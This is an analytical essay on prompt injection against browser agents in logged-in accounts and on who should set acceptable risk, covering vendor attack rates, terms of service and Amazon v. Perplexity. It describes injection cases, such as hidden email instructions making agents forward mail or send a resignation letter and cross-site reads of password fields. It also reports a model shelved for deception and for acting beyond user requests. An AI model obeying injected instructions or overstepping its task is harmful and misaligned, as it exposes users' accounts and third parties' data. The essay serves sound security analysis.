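# Who decides how much risk is acceptable when AI agents act in users' logged-in accounts

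## Agents in logged-in accounts and the risk that defences leave

A browser agent is an AI system that reads web pages and clicks, types and navigates on a user's behalf. The user describes a task in ordinary language, such as booking a table or filling in an expenses form, and the agent carries it out. Several large companies offer one. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Atlas* (2025) announced a browser built around its chatbot, ChatGPT. Google added an agent to Chrome in January 2026, and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, sells one as a Chrome extension. Much of their usefulness comes from working in accounts the user is already logged in to, such as email, shops, office systems and sometimes a bank.

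Suppose a user asks such an agent to draft replies to the morning's email. One message, from a stranger, contains a hidden instruction to forward the user's other emails to the stranger's address. If the agent follows it, the stranger receives those emails, even though the user clicked no bad link and gave away no password. Anthropic's August 2026 announcement, *Claude in Chrome is generally available*, uses this case to explain prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in content an agent reads to make it act against its user's wishes.

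Anthropic's case is hypothetical, but OpenAI has produced something close to it in testing. *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes how OpenAI trained a language model to find attacks on the company's own browser agent. The model tried each idea in a simulator and learned from the result. One attack began with a malicious email in the user's inbox. When the user later asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent read the email, treated its contents as instructions and sent a resignation letter to the user's chief executive instead of writing the reply. OpenAI used the discovery to strengthen the agent's defences.

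### Why an open login matters

When a user signs in to a website, the browser stores a cookie, a small piece of data that it sends back with each later request. While the cookie remains valid, the user has a logged-in session, and the site treats the browser's requests as the user's own. A click by the agent sends the same cookie as a click by the user. Someone breaking into a mailbox from outside must usually steal a password and perhaps get past a second check, such as a code on a phone, but an attacker who gets an instruction to an agent already logged in to the mailbox doesn't need to do either.

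An agent in a user's logged-in account can do about as much damage there as the user could. OpenAI mentions forwarding a sensitive email, sending money, and editing or deleting files in the cloud. It advises users to keep the agent logged out of accounts that a task does not need.

Browsers already have a strong defence called the same-origin policy, which dates from 1995 and stops a script on one site from reading or changing another site's content. An "origin" is the protocol (http or https), host name and port number in a page's address, and the browser compares all three before it gives a script access. This is why a person can keep a dubious site open in one tab and a bank account in the next.

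The same-origin policy restricts scripts, but it doesn't stop a user from copying an account number from one page into another, since the user has presumably decided to do so. An agent can copy the same information without anyone having decided that it should. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers*, trace the problem to the agent's interaction history, its running record of instructions, pages and actions. That record stays available when the agent moves to a new site, so payment details from one page can end up in a form on another.

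To measure how often agents move private data between sites without the user's approval, the researchers built a benchmark, mostly from synthetic pages, that pairs ten categories of page holding private data with five categories of page where the data might end up. They tested five agentic browsers and six language models and found frequent violations, some with no attacker present. For instance, when a user asks for a summary of a page in a text box on that page, the agent might include the contents of a frame supplied by a different site. The researchers' remedy labels each piece of data with its origin and stops the agent to ask for the user's confirmation before the data goes anywhere else. With this remedy, violations on the benchmark fell to zero and tasks took roughly 2 to 6 per cent longer. Transfers that the user approves don't count as violations, so in practice the protection depends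 on how much attention users give to each confirmation request.

### The University of Washington study

*Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy* (Roesner and Kohlbrenner, 2026) is the best-known test of commercial products. It examined seven in late January and early February 2026: Brave Leo AI, ChatGPT Atlas, Chrome with Gemini, Claude for Chrome, Microsoft Edge with Copilot, Firefox AI Mode and Perplexity Comet. The researchers set up a page stating that someone called Alice liked cats, and embedded in it a frame from a second domain stating that she liked horses. They then asked each agent what animals Alice liked. If the answer included horses, the agent had read across the boundary between the two sites. When an agent failed or refused, the researchers repeated the attempt at least three times in fresh chats, because the same request can produce different behaviour.

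Four of the seven agents (Atlas in "Agent Mode", Chrome with Gemini, Claude for Chrome and Comet) read the other site's frame and could also type into web pages. Theft between sites requires both abilities, which together let an agent read data on one site and enter it on another. All seven worked with the personalised pages that the user sees. Atlas in Agent Mode and Claude for Chrome would also report the contents of a password field that showed only dots on the screen.

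Roesner and Kohlbrenner completed the attack on Atlas in both directions, using a simplified injection. An outer page took content from a frame inside it, and a frame took content from the page around it. The second direction is more worrying because a malicious advertisement on an email site would be in the frame's position, whereas most pages that hold secrets refuse to appear inside other sites. Chrome, Claude and Comet met the preconditions for the attack and would be exposed if an injection succeeded. These agents rejected a crude attempt, but the researchers had not set out to write sophisticated injections. Brave, Edge and Firefox lacked the preconditions, but they could also do much less. Firefox AI Mode gave the model little beyond the text of a page the user had asked it to summarise.

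The researchers conclude that, for the exposed products, the same-origin policy is now only as strong as the agent's resistance to prompt injection. I think this result matters most for deciding how much risk is acceptable.

 A rule that the browser enforced every time has given way, in these products, to a defence that works most of the time.

The researchers reported their findings to every vendor more than 60 days before publication. Brave, Google and Microsoft sent what the paper calls thoughtful responses. OpenAI declined the report, saying it contained no full end-to-end prompt injection attack. Anthropic and Firefox did not reply. Perplexity had not replied when the paper appeared, though a later account from the University of Washington lists it with OpenAI as having declined. Roesner and Kohlbrenner count it as a flaw if a single successful injection would open one site's data to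 another, while OpenAI wanted to see the successful injection. Each standard implies a view of how much risk is tolerable, and OpenAI used its own to decide whether to accept the report.

The study's results call for some caution because gifts from Microsoft paid for part of the work and Microsoft's product came out among the safer ones, although the researchers have published their test pages so that others can repeat it. The products have also changed. According to OpenAI's *Evolving Atlas into ChatGPT for browser-based agentic work*, the company scheduled Atlas, which failed the test, to stop working on 9 August 2026 and moved its browser agent into the ChatGPT desktop app and a Chrome extension. The new versions also support account logins, so the general design is still in use. The paper recommends that users avoid agentic browsers for now. The Roesner and Kohlbrenner question-and-answer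 page only advises caution, especially with Claude for Chrome, which can run its own code inside web pages.

### Why some risk remains

A language model processes text as a single sequence and predicts what comes next. The company's standing instructions, the user's request and the body of a stranger's email all enter that sequence. Developers can mark which part is which and train the model to give the user's words priority, but the model has no separate channel for commands.

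The UK's National Cyber Security Centre has published *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* by David C, one of its technical directors. He compares prompt injection with SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a web form and the database runs them. Programmers can prevent SQL injection by sending the form's contents to the database in a way that stops them from ever running as a command. He sees no equivalent for language models and thinks there may never be one. He calls such a model an "inherently confusable deputy". An ordinary confused deputy, which programmers can usually repair, is a program with special privileges that an outsider tricks into using them on the outsider's behalf.

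Developers rely instead on probabilistic defences, which stop most attacks but cannot guarantee stopping any particular one. They train models against known attacks, scan incoming pages for suspicious text and check the agent's actions before they run. In December 2025 OpenAI wrote that prompt injection, like scams and social engineering, "is unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". The same month Parker (2025), writing for Google's Chrome security team, called injection through web content the primary new threat to all agentic browsers in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*. A few weeks earlier, Anthropic had stated that no browser agent is immune to prompt injection. All three companies sell these products and would gain from being able to say the opposite, so their admissions are fairly good evidence that the risk remains.

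Newer results are more encouraging. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reported that no attack succeeded against one Anthropic model in 129 browser test scenarios with extra safeguards on. Yet Anthropic still described prompt injection as "a moving target" when it announced the general release of its extension that August. A model that resists every attack testers have thought of can still fail against a new one.

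David C argues that, since designers cannot reduce the chance of a successful attack to zero, they should use fixed rules outside the model to limit what an attack can achieve. He likes the proposal that a model handling text from some party should have no more privileges than that party has. A stranger cannot forward the user's mail, so an agent reading a stranger's message could not do so either. It could still draft a reply, but the user would have to send it, and a user who wanted the whole inbox dealt with would find the agent much less useful. He adds that a language model may be the wrong tool where the remaining risk is intolerable, though somebody still has to judge whether it is.

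### Three decisions and five answers

Residual risk is the chance and size of harm that remain after all defences are in place. An agent that attackers hijack once in ten thousand hostile emails poses a small risk if it can only write drafts, and a larger one if it can make payments.

Somebody has to decide how much residual risk to allow. An acceptance criterion is a stated limit that a product must meet before release, or to stay in use. In the email case, it might cap how often a hostile message may succeed against an agent that can send mail. Somebody also has to decide whether to tell users the failure rate, the conditions of the tests behind it and the kinds of harm a failure could cause. A third question is who bears the loss if the forwarded emails contain what a thief needs to empty an account. Settling one of these questions does not settle the others. A company could hold itself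 to a strict limit without disclosing it, and a bank could end up refunding losses from a product whose defences it had no say in.

The parties have very different powers. The agent company builds the defences and chooses the settings. The user picks the tasks and opens the accounts. The site that holds an account, such as a mail provider or a shop, receives the agent's requests and may try to block them, and a bank carries out payments. Courts usually act after a loss, while regulators can set rules before one. The people who wrote the other emails in the inbox have no say. They never chose to use an agent, but the attack exposes their words too.

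Five views compete over who should decide:

- The company that builds the agent should decide, because it sees the attacks and can change the defences fastest.
- The user should decide, by accepting the terms and choosing what to connect, because the accounts and most of the benefits are the user's.
- Whoever pays for a loss should set the limit, much as payment law gives banks a reason to prevent an unauthorised transfer (a payment made without the account holder's authority) by limiting the holder's liability for it.
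- Courts should decide through product liability, by asking after an injury whether the agent had a design defect, meaning a danger built into it that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced.
- Public authorities should set a minimum level of safety that companies cannot undercut and users cannot sign away.

This disagreement is partly about values, such as how much risk adults may take with their own accounts, but evidence can inform much of it. Evidence can help show whether users can judge the danger to a particular inbox from an attack success rate, which is the share of test attacks that get the agent to do what the attacker wanted under stated conditions. It can also help show how much real choice users have over default permissions, which are the sites and actions open to an agent if the user changes no setting. The same doubt about choice applies to approval prompts, which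 ask the user to confirm an action before the agent takes it, and to automatic approval, in which software checks and clears the actions instead. People also disagree about informed consent, which requires that a person was told the material risks, understood them and was free to refuse. It is hard to say what understanding the risks would mean when the company itself cannot predict which attack will succeed.

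## The view that the company building the agent should decide

An agent company knows more about the attacks than anyone else, though it can't predict which one will get through. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, the safety document released with the model, notes that an attacker can send one malicious email to a thousand inboxes and take over every agent that summarises it. The company can look for the pattern across all thousand users, each of whom sees at most one odd message.

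The company can also attack its own product in ways that outsiders can't. The program that found the resignation-letter attack on Atlas could read the agent's private reasoning after each attempt, which OpenAI doesn't show to users. According to OpenAI, the program found strategies that its human testers had missed and that no outside report had mentioned. Some of these strategies steered the agent through a harmful task dozens of steps long.

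The company can also make repairs quickly. When the program finds an attack that works, OpenAI trains a new version of the model to resist it and sends that version to every user, as it did for Atlas in December 2025. Simon Willison, a software developer who doubts that anyone can build a safe browser agent, counts this as a strength. In *Dane Stuckey (OpenAI CISO) on prompt injection risks for ChatGPT Atlas* (2025), he wrote that a central operator can watch its whole user base, so a new attack should work only for a short time. The first victims are still harmed, but a court or regulator could hardly act faster.

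The Fable 5.1 card also offers some evidence for a less obvious argument, that the company should decide because a safeguard against one danger can make another worse. Anthropic surrounds the model with filters meant to stop people from using it for hacking or biological weapons, and when a filter triggers, an older model answers instead. In a browser test without the usual protections against injection, the sessions that switched to an older model made up about a sixth of the attempts but 21 of the 29 successful attacks. The filters seem to have made injection attacks more likely to succeed in that test, though no attack succeeded with the protections on. If an outside body capped only the injection rate, a company might meet the cap by loosening its hacking filter. Someone has to weigh the two dangers together, and at present only the company has the data to do it.

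The company's greater knowledge does not by itself show that it should choose the limit. A surgeon knows more about an operation than the patient does, but the patient still decides whether to have it. The argument also has to assume that the company will use its knowledge in its users' interest. The release record gives some evidence about whether it will.

### Release dates and attack rates

| Date | Release | Attack success rate the company reported |
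|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | Claude for Chrome, invited testers | 23.6% without mitigations, 11.2% with them |
| October 2025 | ChatGPT Atlas | Defences described without a rate |
| November 2025 | Claude for Chrome beta, all users on the Max plan (other paid plans from December) | About 1% |
| December 2025 | Atlas security update | None |
| August 2026 | Claude in Chrome, general release | 0% for Opus 5 and Sonnet 5, 0.3% for Fable 5 |

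*Piloting Claude for Chrome* (Willison, 2025) quotes Anthropic's first figures from the company's announcement. The figures came from 123 test cases and apply to "autonomous mode", in which the extension acted without asking the user. Anthropic advised against using that mode. By default, the pilot version asked the user before it published content, made a purchase or shared personal data, and the user could choose which sites it worked on.

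The November figure came from a tougher procedure, in which an automated attacker combined techniques that had worked before and had 100 attempts at each test environment. Anthropic's *Mitigating the risk of prompt injections in browser use* says that a 1 per cent rate "still represents meaningful risk" and that the company's progress had "informed our decision" to widen access.

By the following August, no attacks in Anthropic's earlier test succeeded against the newest models, even with the extra protections off, so the company replaced the test with one that used stronger attacks from professional testers. The zeros and the 0.3 per cent in the table come from the new test. Against the same attacks, the model and protections that Anthropic had offered to Max users the previous November failed 16.7 per cent of the time. Anthropic checked the successful attacks by hand and judged them all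 low in severity. It wrote that its defences "give us the confidence" to release the extension generally.

An outsider can infer from these steps roughly how much risk Anthropic was willing to accept: about 11 per cent for a small group of invited testers, about 1 per cent for a beta that began on one subscription plan and reached the other paid plans a month later, and close to zero for the general release. This order is sensible and suggests that the test results influenced the releases.

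But as the extension became more resistant to attack, Anthropic gave it more autonomy instead of keeping the whole improvement as extra safety. In August 2025 the company advised users not to let the extension act without confirmation, and a year later automatic approval was the default. And if the attack success rate falls tenfold while the number of users grows a hundredfold, attackers will reach ten times as many victims, other things being equal. Anthropic alone decided how to divide the improvement between safety, convenience and growth, and that was a decision about acceptable risk.

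OpenAI took a different approach when it launched Atlas. Its chief information security officer, Dane Stuckey, listed the defences: extensive red-teaming (attacking one's own product to find its weak points), new training methods and several overlapping safeguards. He also called prompt injection "a frontier, unsolved security problem". For sensitive sites, he described a "Watch Mode" that would pause the agent if the user moved to another tab. When Willison tried it on an online bank and on GitHub, where programmers store code, the agent kept working after he switched to another application.

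Two months after the launch, OpenAI announced the new class of attacks and the update against them. It had been testing the agent since long before the launch, so this was hardly negligence. In effect, though, its policy was to release the product, keep attacking it and fix what broke. OpenAI thereby accepted some level of risk without stating what it was, and people who used Atlas between October and December were exposed to a weakness that nobody had yet found. OpenAI defends the policy by saying that its own program is finding new attack strategies before criminals use them.

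### The missing acceptance criterion

Neither Anthropic's announcements of November 2025 and August 2026 nor OpenAI's account of the Atlas update gives a number above which the company would have held its product back. The prompt injection chapter of the Fable 5.1 card reports many results but no threshold for passing. The companies may well have limits in internal documents, but without a published one, an outsider can't tell whether 1 per cent met a standard Anthropic had set in advance or whether Anthropic judged it acceptable only after seeing the result.

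Anthropic does publish thresholds for some other dangers. Its compliance framework defines two levels of capability for manipulating the public. A model reaches the upper level if it can run a deceptive influence campaign from start to finish with less than 10 per cent human oversight, and can also build trust and change people's beliefs without their noticing. In testing, a version of Fable 5.1's underlying model with reduced safety training scored in the range associated with that level. Anthropic classed the result as inconclusive because the test had become too easy to separate strong models and its targets were simulated people. Both reasons are reasonable, but the same company set the threshold, ran the test and judged whether the result counted.

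In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), who reviews each major model release at length, makes a similar complaint about the threshold for biological weapons. He agrees with Anthropic that its November 2026 model did not cross that threshold, but he asks how high the test scores would have had to go before Anthropic decided otherwise. He says the company generally gathers a lot of data and then goes by feel, though he adds that this usually leads to good decisions.

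A decent argument against setting a fixed limit on prompt injection failures is that the test can become too easy. Suppose Anthropic had promised in 2025 never to release a browser agent that failed more than 1 per cent of the company's original test. By mid-2026 its new models would have met that limit with no added protection, while harder attacks still succeeded against one of them, Opus 5, 3.8 per cent of the time under the same conditions. Users would have learned little from Anthropic keeping its promise.

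A better criterion would set the testing procedure as well as the numerical limit. It could specify who supplies new attacks and how often, how many attempts the attacker gets, which protections are on, and how severe a successful attack must be to block release. Anthropic already reports nearly all of this with its results, but it would still need to commit to a limit before the results come in.

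### What the companies disclose

Anthropic gives the most detail. For Fable 5.1, it reports separate attack success rates for browser use, coding and general control of a computer through its screen, and it shows how much the added protections help. With protections on, no attack succeeded in 110 browser scenarios and 0.07 per cent succeeded in the computer-control test, but the strongest automated attacker succeeded in 12.8 per cent of its attempts in coding. Anthropic calls this attacker highly permissive because it had trained on the scenarios used to score it.

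An earlier model had the opposite weakness. VentureBeat reported that Claude Opus 4.6, whose system card appeared in February 2026, resisted all 200 prompt injection attempts in a restricted coding test. When it controlled a computer through the screen without safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8 per cent of the time. The chance of at least one success within 200 attempts was 78.6 per cent without safeguards and 57.1 per cent with them. Publishing only the coding result would have been accurate, but it would have badly misled anyone planning to let the model control a desktop. Later Anthropic cards have kept a section on prompt injection. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, from late September, reports results similar to or better than those of Opus 5 on every such test.

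OpenAI now discloses more than it did. It gave no attack rate when it announced the December 2025 update to Atlas, but in August 2026 it added prompt injection results to the system card for its GPT-5.6 model. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that attacks typed directly into the chat rarely worked, but that attacks worked more often when they arrived through tools and outside content, which is the route that matters for a browser agent.

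Google explains the design of its defences in Chrome more fully than most companies do. A second model checks each action that the main model proposes. Google keeps this second model away from web content so that a hostile page can't influence it. Chrome also limits the agent to sites relevant to the task. Google's aim, as quoted by 9to5Google, is to make harm "difficult and costly" for attackers, but this aim doesn't include a numerical target.

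Google has published rates for its models, however. SecurityWeek reported on a 2025 study in which an automated attacker generated many hidden instructions and refined the promising ones until something worked. In an email scenario, its success rate fell from 99.8 per cent against Gemini 2.0 to 53.6 per cent against Gemini 2.5. Both models are now old. Google deserves credit for publishing a figure as bad as 53.6 per cent, but that figure is for the model and doesn't directly measure the finished product that Chrome users get.

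PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* lists several of Microsoft's defences, including a technique for marking untrusted text so that the model can tell it apart from instructions. Attack rates for Microsoft's agent in Edge, or for Perplexity's Comet, are hard to find.

Outside testing fills part of the gap. The security firm Gray Swan, working with model developers and with government institutes in Britain and the United States, built a benchmark of 1,804 attacks, selected from entries to public competitions, that worked well across different models. According to the Fable 5.1 card, an attacker with 15 attempts succeeded against that model 1 per cent of the time. Among other companies' models, Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash did best, at 9.2 per cent, and most of the others fell between 24 and 53 per cent.

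Gray Swan tested the Claude models without their special protections against injection, but it tested the others through their public services, which may include extra safeguards. The benchmark also covers coding, tools and screen control, with no separate category for browsers. Even so, the spread in results is wide enough to matter. If each company decides how much risk is acceptable, customers of different companies may face very different amounts of it, and most have no easy way to find out how much.

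### Willison's objection and the company's interests

When Anthropic announced its pilot, Willison called 11.2 per cent "a catastrophic failure rate". Two days earlier he had written that he expected the whole idea of an agent in a browser extension to be "fatally flawed". He holds that in application security even 99 per cent "is a failing grade", because an attacker looks for the 1 per cent that fails and then reuses it, whereas a machine part that fails 1 per cent of the time does so more or less at random.

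The 11.2 per cent figure overstates the risk to the pilot's users, because it applied to a mode that Anthropic told them to avoid. Willison thought the approach looked doomed, but within a year Anthropic had brought the rate to zero or nearly zero on a harder test. His standard was complete reliability, however, which Anthropic doesn't claim to have reached.

Anthropic saw the number as a reason to run a small trial, while Willison saw it as a reason to stop. Neither was wrong about the attacks, but they disagreed about how much a useful product is worth and how bad a stolen inbox is. Their dispute bears on who should decide because knowing more about prompt injection doesn't make anyone an authority on those questions.

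The company also has a financial interest in the decision. An agent that asks about every click is tedious to use, so each confirmation the company removes makes the product easier to sell. Anthropic opened its August 2026 announcement by saying that Claude could now act without approval for every step. If something goes wrong, the loss usually falls first on the user or the people who wrote to the user, and terms of service commonly cap what the company owes. Even a company that is honest about its test results can therefore accept more risk than its users would.

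The Decoder's *OpenAI admits prompt injection may never be fully solved* finds this bias in OpenAI's comparison of prompt injection with online scams. The article argues that the comparison shifts responsibility towards users, because people can learn to spot scams that exploit their inattention, but only the developer can fix the technical flaw that prompt injection exploits. This criticism seems partly right. OpenAI was mainly explaining why the problem will last, and most of the announcement covered its own repairs. But it also told users to check confirmations carefully and avoid broad instructions, and Willison considers it unfair to expect almost any user to make security decisions of this kind.

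A company that sets its own limit on risk also decides which warnings to take seriously. OpenAI may have had good reasons for declining the University of Washington researchers' report, but the researchers had nobody else to appeal to.

Defenders of the company view answer that reputation restrains these interests, since a widely reported theft would drive customers away. This restraint works best for harms that people can trace. A user whose emails leak after an agent reads a hidden instruction may never learn how it happened, and would have trouble proving it.

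Business customers probably exert more pressure. Their security staff can read attack rates and ask about the high ones, and Anthropic says it publishes its results partly "to help customers make informed deployment decisions". On its enterprise plans, administrators can restrict the Chrome extension to approved sites. Household subscribers benefit somewhat from this pressure because they get the same models, but they have no administrator to limit which sites the extension can use.

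### Releases that companies held back

The best reply to the charge of self-interest would be an example of a company giving up revenue for safety. In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said it did so because the model had shown high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond what users had asked for without checking with them (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*).

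OpenAI gave up potential profit by cancelling the model. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, notes that observers had expected it to be much better at handling tasks without human help, which is the quality that makes agents profitable. But OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier that month and two more models the week before, so its customers already had new models to use.

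Ray and Gangwar don't report prompt injection as a reason for the decision, so the decision doesn't show that OpenAI would cancel a release because strangers could hijack the model too often. It still matters for browser agents, because a model that oversteps its task can do damage in a logged-in account even without an attacker.

An earlier delay happened because OpenAI could not rule out "critical" hacking abilities in its coming model, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August. OpenAI expanded its safety testing and paused internal work that fell short of stricter security requirements. The paused work included a large training run, which OpenAI restarted on 28 August once the new requirements were in place. The company published the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) on 3 September, less than four weeks after the Axios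 report.

Anthropic's staged release of its Chrome extension is better evidence on prompt injection than either of these examples. The company kept the extension from most of its paying customers for about four months, and it says it used the pilot to test the product while "shoring up our defenses" against prompt injection. So a company can hold back a product over this risk, at least for a while, without a regulator telling it to.

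Anthropic began with an invitation-only pilot, but nothing obliged its competitors to do the same. OpenAI launched Atlas two months later, while its security chief was calling the problem unsolved. When each company sets its own limit, a cautious company may lose customers to a rival that asks them fewer questions and releases its product sooner.

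## The view that the user decides by accepting the terms

No single limit on risk suits everyone who might use a browser agent. Someone whose inbox holds newsletters and delivery notices would lose little if a stranger read it, while a leak from a divorce lawyer's inbox could hurt dozens of people. The benefits vary too. An agent that fills in forms saves most people a few minutes, but it may let someone who can barely use a mouse manage an account without help. The company that builds the agent knows a lot about attacks, but it doesn't know what is in the inbox or how much the user would mind losing it.

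People who would leave the decision to users also point out that the accounts are the users' own. Adults can give a cleaner a house key or let an assistant read their mail without having to show that the risk falls below an official limit. Someone who finds a browser agent too dangerous can keep it out of their bank account or not install it.

A contract that limits what a company pays for losses isn't necessarily unfair. American parcel carriers commonly limit their liability to $100 unless the sender declares a higher value and pays more, because a carrier can't tell what a package is worth. A company that offers an AI agent can't tell what a user's inbox is worth either. If it had to insure every inbox at the same price, users with little to lose would subsidize those with more at stake, such as lawyers. Anthropic says in its *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) that the limits on its liability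 are essential and that it wouldn't offer its services on the same terms without them.

The comparison with parcels is limited, however, because a sender can buy more cover for a valuable parcel, while neither OpenAI nor Anthropic offers that option in its consumer terms. If the lawyer and the newsletter reader pay the same subscription, they get the same cap.

### What users agree to

ChatGPT users outside Europe accept both OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), effective 1 January, and its *Service terms* (2026), updated on 13 November. Under a clause on agents in the *Service terms*, users decide how much access to give agents and are responsible for the agents' actions, their purchases and "content they share on your behalf". Users must also supervise agents in a way that suits the task. Anthropic's terms, in the version effective 8 October 2025, make the user responsible for "all Actions",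 which covers what Claude does on the user's behalf in response to the user's input.

These clauses fit an agent that does what its user asked, but they are harder to apply to one that has been hijacked. If a stranger's hidden instruction makes the agent forward private files, the user could argue that the agent was no longer acting on the user's behalf. The company could answer that the user had given the agent access to the mailbox and agreed to supervise it. Neither contract mentions prompt injection or resolves this dispute.

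Both companies explain the danger elsewhere. OpenAI did so in its December 2025 post about Atlas, and Anthropic in its announcement of the Chrome extension's general release. But users agree to the terms, not to the announcements. Anthropic comes closest to a warning in its terms when it tells users that actions may not "operate as you intended", which sounds more like a caution about mistakes than about strangers taking control. A person could read every word of either contract and still not learn of the main risk in using the product. (Whether people read or understand such documents is a separate problem.)

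Both companies also provide their services "as is", meaning they make no promise about quality. OpenAI declines to promise that a user's content will be secure. Anthropic puts its disclaimer in capital letters and says this is to make sure people see it.

The differences lie mainly in how much money a user could recover and where the user could claim it:

| Company and version | Cap on damages | Most that a $20-a-month subscriber could recover after a year | Where disputes go |
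|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, outside Europe (1 January 2026) | 12 months' fees or $100, whichever is greater | $240 | Arbitration, with no class actions |
| OpenAI, Europe and the UK (undated) | No fixed cap for consumers | The full loss | The user's local courts |
| Anthropic (8 October 2025) | Six months' fees or $100, whichever is greater | $120 | Courts in San Francisco |
| Perplexity (23 January 2026) | Six months' fees or $100, whichever is greater | $120 | Arbitration, with no class actions |

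The Perplexity cap comes from *Perplexity Terms of Service*, a page on ConductAtlas, which archives and summarises companies' contracts. Perplexity's own *Terms of Service* (2026) cover its websites, search engine and mobile app. Its Comet browser has separate terms, so the figures are a guide to the company's general approach and may not apply to Comet.

The $100 minimum is common. Loyal Agents, a project that surveyed AI companies' terms in April 2026, found the same figure in the consumer terms of xAI, which makes the Grok chatbot. Google and Microsoft have used different sums in the general terms that cover most of their consumer services. Google's US terms of May 2024 capped liability at $200 or 12 months' fees, whichever was greater, and sent disputes to courts in its home county. Microsoft's services agreement of September 2025 capped liability at one month's fee, or $10 for a free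 service, and required US consumers to use arbitration. The caps vary, but none is close to the value of a mailbox.

In arbitration, a private arbitrator decides the case instead of a judge and jury. OpenAI gives users 30 days after creating an account to opt out of arbitration, and it lets them take individual claims to a small claims court. Its ban on class actions may matter more than the arbitration requirement, because a single attack can hit many users at once. If each victim can recover at most a few hundred dollars, hardly any will find a lawyer, but a thousand claims together could be worth bringing. OpenAI's procedure groups similar claims in batches of up to 50 once 25 or more people with the same or similar lawyers file within 90 days. To use it, victims would have to find out about the attack and about one another.

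Anthropic's terms have no arbitration clause or class-action waiver, so its customers could sue together, although they would have to do so in San Francisco.

### A $5,000 loss

Suppose a subscriber in California has paid $20 a month for a year. A hidden instruction in an email makes the agent send a folder of tax and medical records to a stranger. The subscriber spends $5,000 on a lawyer and on undoing the identity theft that follows. The thief makes no payment from the subscriber's bank account, so the rules on refunding unauthorised transfers don't help.

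Under OpenAI's cap, the user could recover at most $240 of the $5,000, or just under 5 per cent. The limit would be $120 under Anthropic's terms or Perplexity's general terms, $240 under Google's and $20 under Microsoft's. A user of the free version would be limited to $100 at OpenAI, Anthropic or Perplexity. For someone on a $200-a-month plan, the limit would be $2,400 at OpenAI and $1,200 at the other two. To recover the whole $5,000, a subscriber would need to have paid OpenAI about $417 a month, or Anthropic about $833.

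These sums are maximums, and the subscriber might well get nothing. OpenAI excludes "indirect" and "consequential" losses, and it would probably argue that the cost of recovering from identity theft is one of these. Anthropic also excludes direct losses, even those that its own negligence caused, so its cap matters only if a court refuses to enforce the exclusion. The subscriber would also have to prove that the hidden instruction caused the leak, probably with records that the company holds.

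The subscriber could also owe money. Suppose the folder also held a former spouse's records, and the former spouse sued Anthropic. Anthropic's terms require users to cover its losses and legal fees from claims arising out of their use of the service. OpenAI requires this only of businesses and organisations. All these limits apply only as far as the law allows, and the law restricts unfair terms, so what a court would award could differ from what the contracts provide.

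A consumer in London or Paris would be in a much better position. In its *Europe Terms of Use*, OpenAI promises "reasonable skill and care" and accepts responsibility for losses that were reasonably foreseeable when the user accepted the terms. OpenAI has itself said that a hijacked agent might forward a sensitive email, so it would struggle to argue that the leak was unforeseeable. It could still point to its clause on agents, which is also part of the European contract. The user could sue for the full $5,000 in a local court under local law.

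The Londoner would lose this better treatment if they were a freelancer using the agent for business, because OpenAI's addendum for business use restores both the cap of 12 months' fees or $100 and California law. Anthropic also has separate terms with its Irish company, effective 28 September 2025, and concedes in its main terms that some jurisdictions don't allow every limit it sets.

OpenAI offers consumers across Europe a contract without a $100 cap. This weakens the argument that an agent can be cheap only if users bear nearly all the losses, though OpenAI may expect few European claims or may be covering their cost from its other customers. Americans who accept the cap have not chosen it over a more expensive plan with better protection, because OpenAI offers consumers in each place only one set of terms, and those who reject it can't use the product.

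### Amazon v. Perplexity

Amazon disputes the example's assumption that users have the right to put their accounts at risk. It runs the servers behind each shopping account, and it maintains that a customer's permission doesn't entitle a company's agent to enter.

Before Perplexity released Comet in 2025, Amazon told Perplexity's chief executive that the company's AI products could not use the Amazon store, but Comet's agent used it anyway. When a customer asks for a product, the agent takes screenshots of the page and sends them from the customer's computer to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions for navigating the site. Browsers normally identify themselves to websites with a short piece of text called a user-agent string. Perplexity chose not to use one that would reveal the agent, so Amazon could not easily block it. Amazon's *Demand to Cease and Desist* (2025), dated 31 October,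 accused Perplexity of disguising Comet as Google Chrome.

Amazon sued Perplexity that November under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking, and a similar California statute. The federal Act required Amazon to show, among other things, that Perplexity had intentionally accessed its computers without authorisation. In March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney granted a preliminary injunction, a temporary order made before trial, after indicating at the hearing that it was a close call. She treated the customer's consent as insufficient, finding strong evidence that Perplexity entered accounts "with the Amazon user's permission but without authorization by Amazon".

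The law firm Jones Day explains in *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) that Judge Chesney relied on the 2016 decision in *Facebook v. Power Ventures*. Power Ventures ran a service that brought a person's social networks together on one page, and it sent promotional messages through Facebook with its users' agreement. The appeals court held it liable for continuing after Facebook told it to stop. Judge Chesney also ordered Perplexity to destroy the Amazon data its agents had collected. The appeals court suspended her order while it considered the case.

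On 4 August 2026 three judges of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, set the injunction aside. Judge Milan Smith wrote the opinion, *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI* (2026). He concluded that Perplexity probably had not accessed Amazon's computers, because its servers never communicated with Amazon's directly. The customer had accessed them, using the agent as a tool. Because the Act is mainly a criminal statute, the court read any ambiguity in the defendant's favour. Smith worried that Amazon's interpretation could expose ordinary customers to prosecution for helping Perplexity get in.

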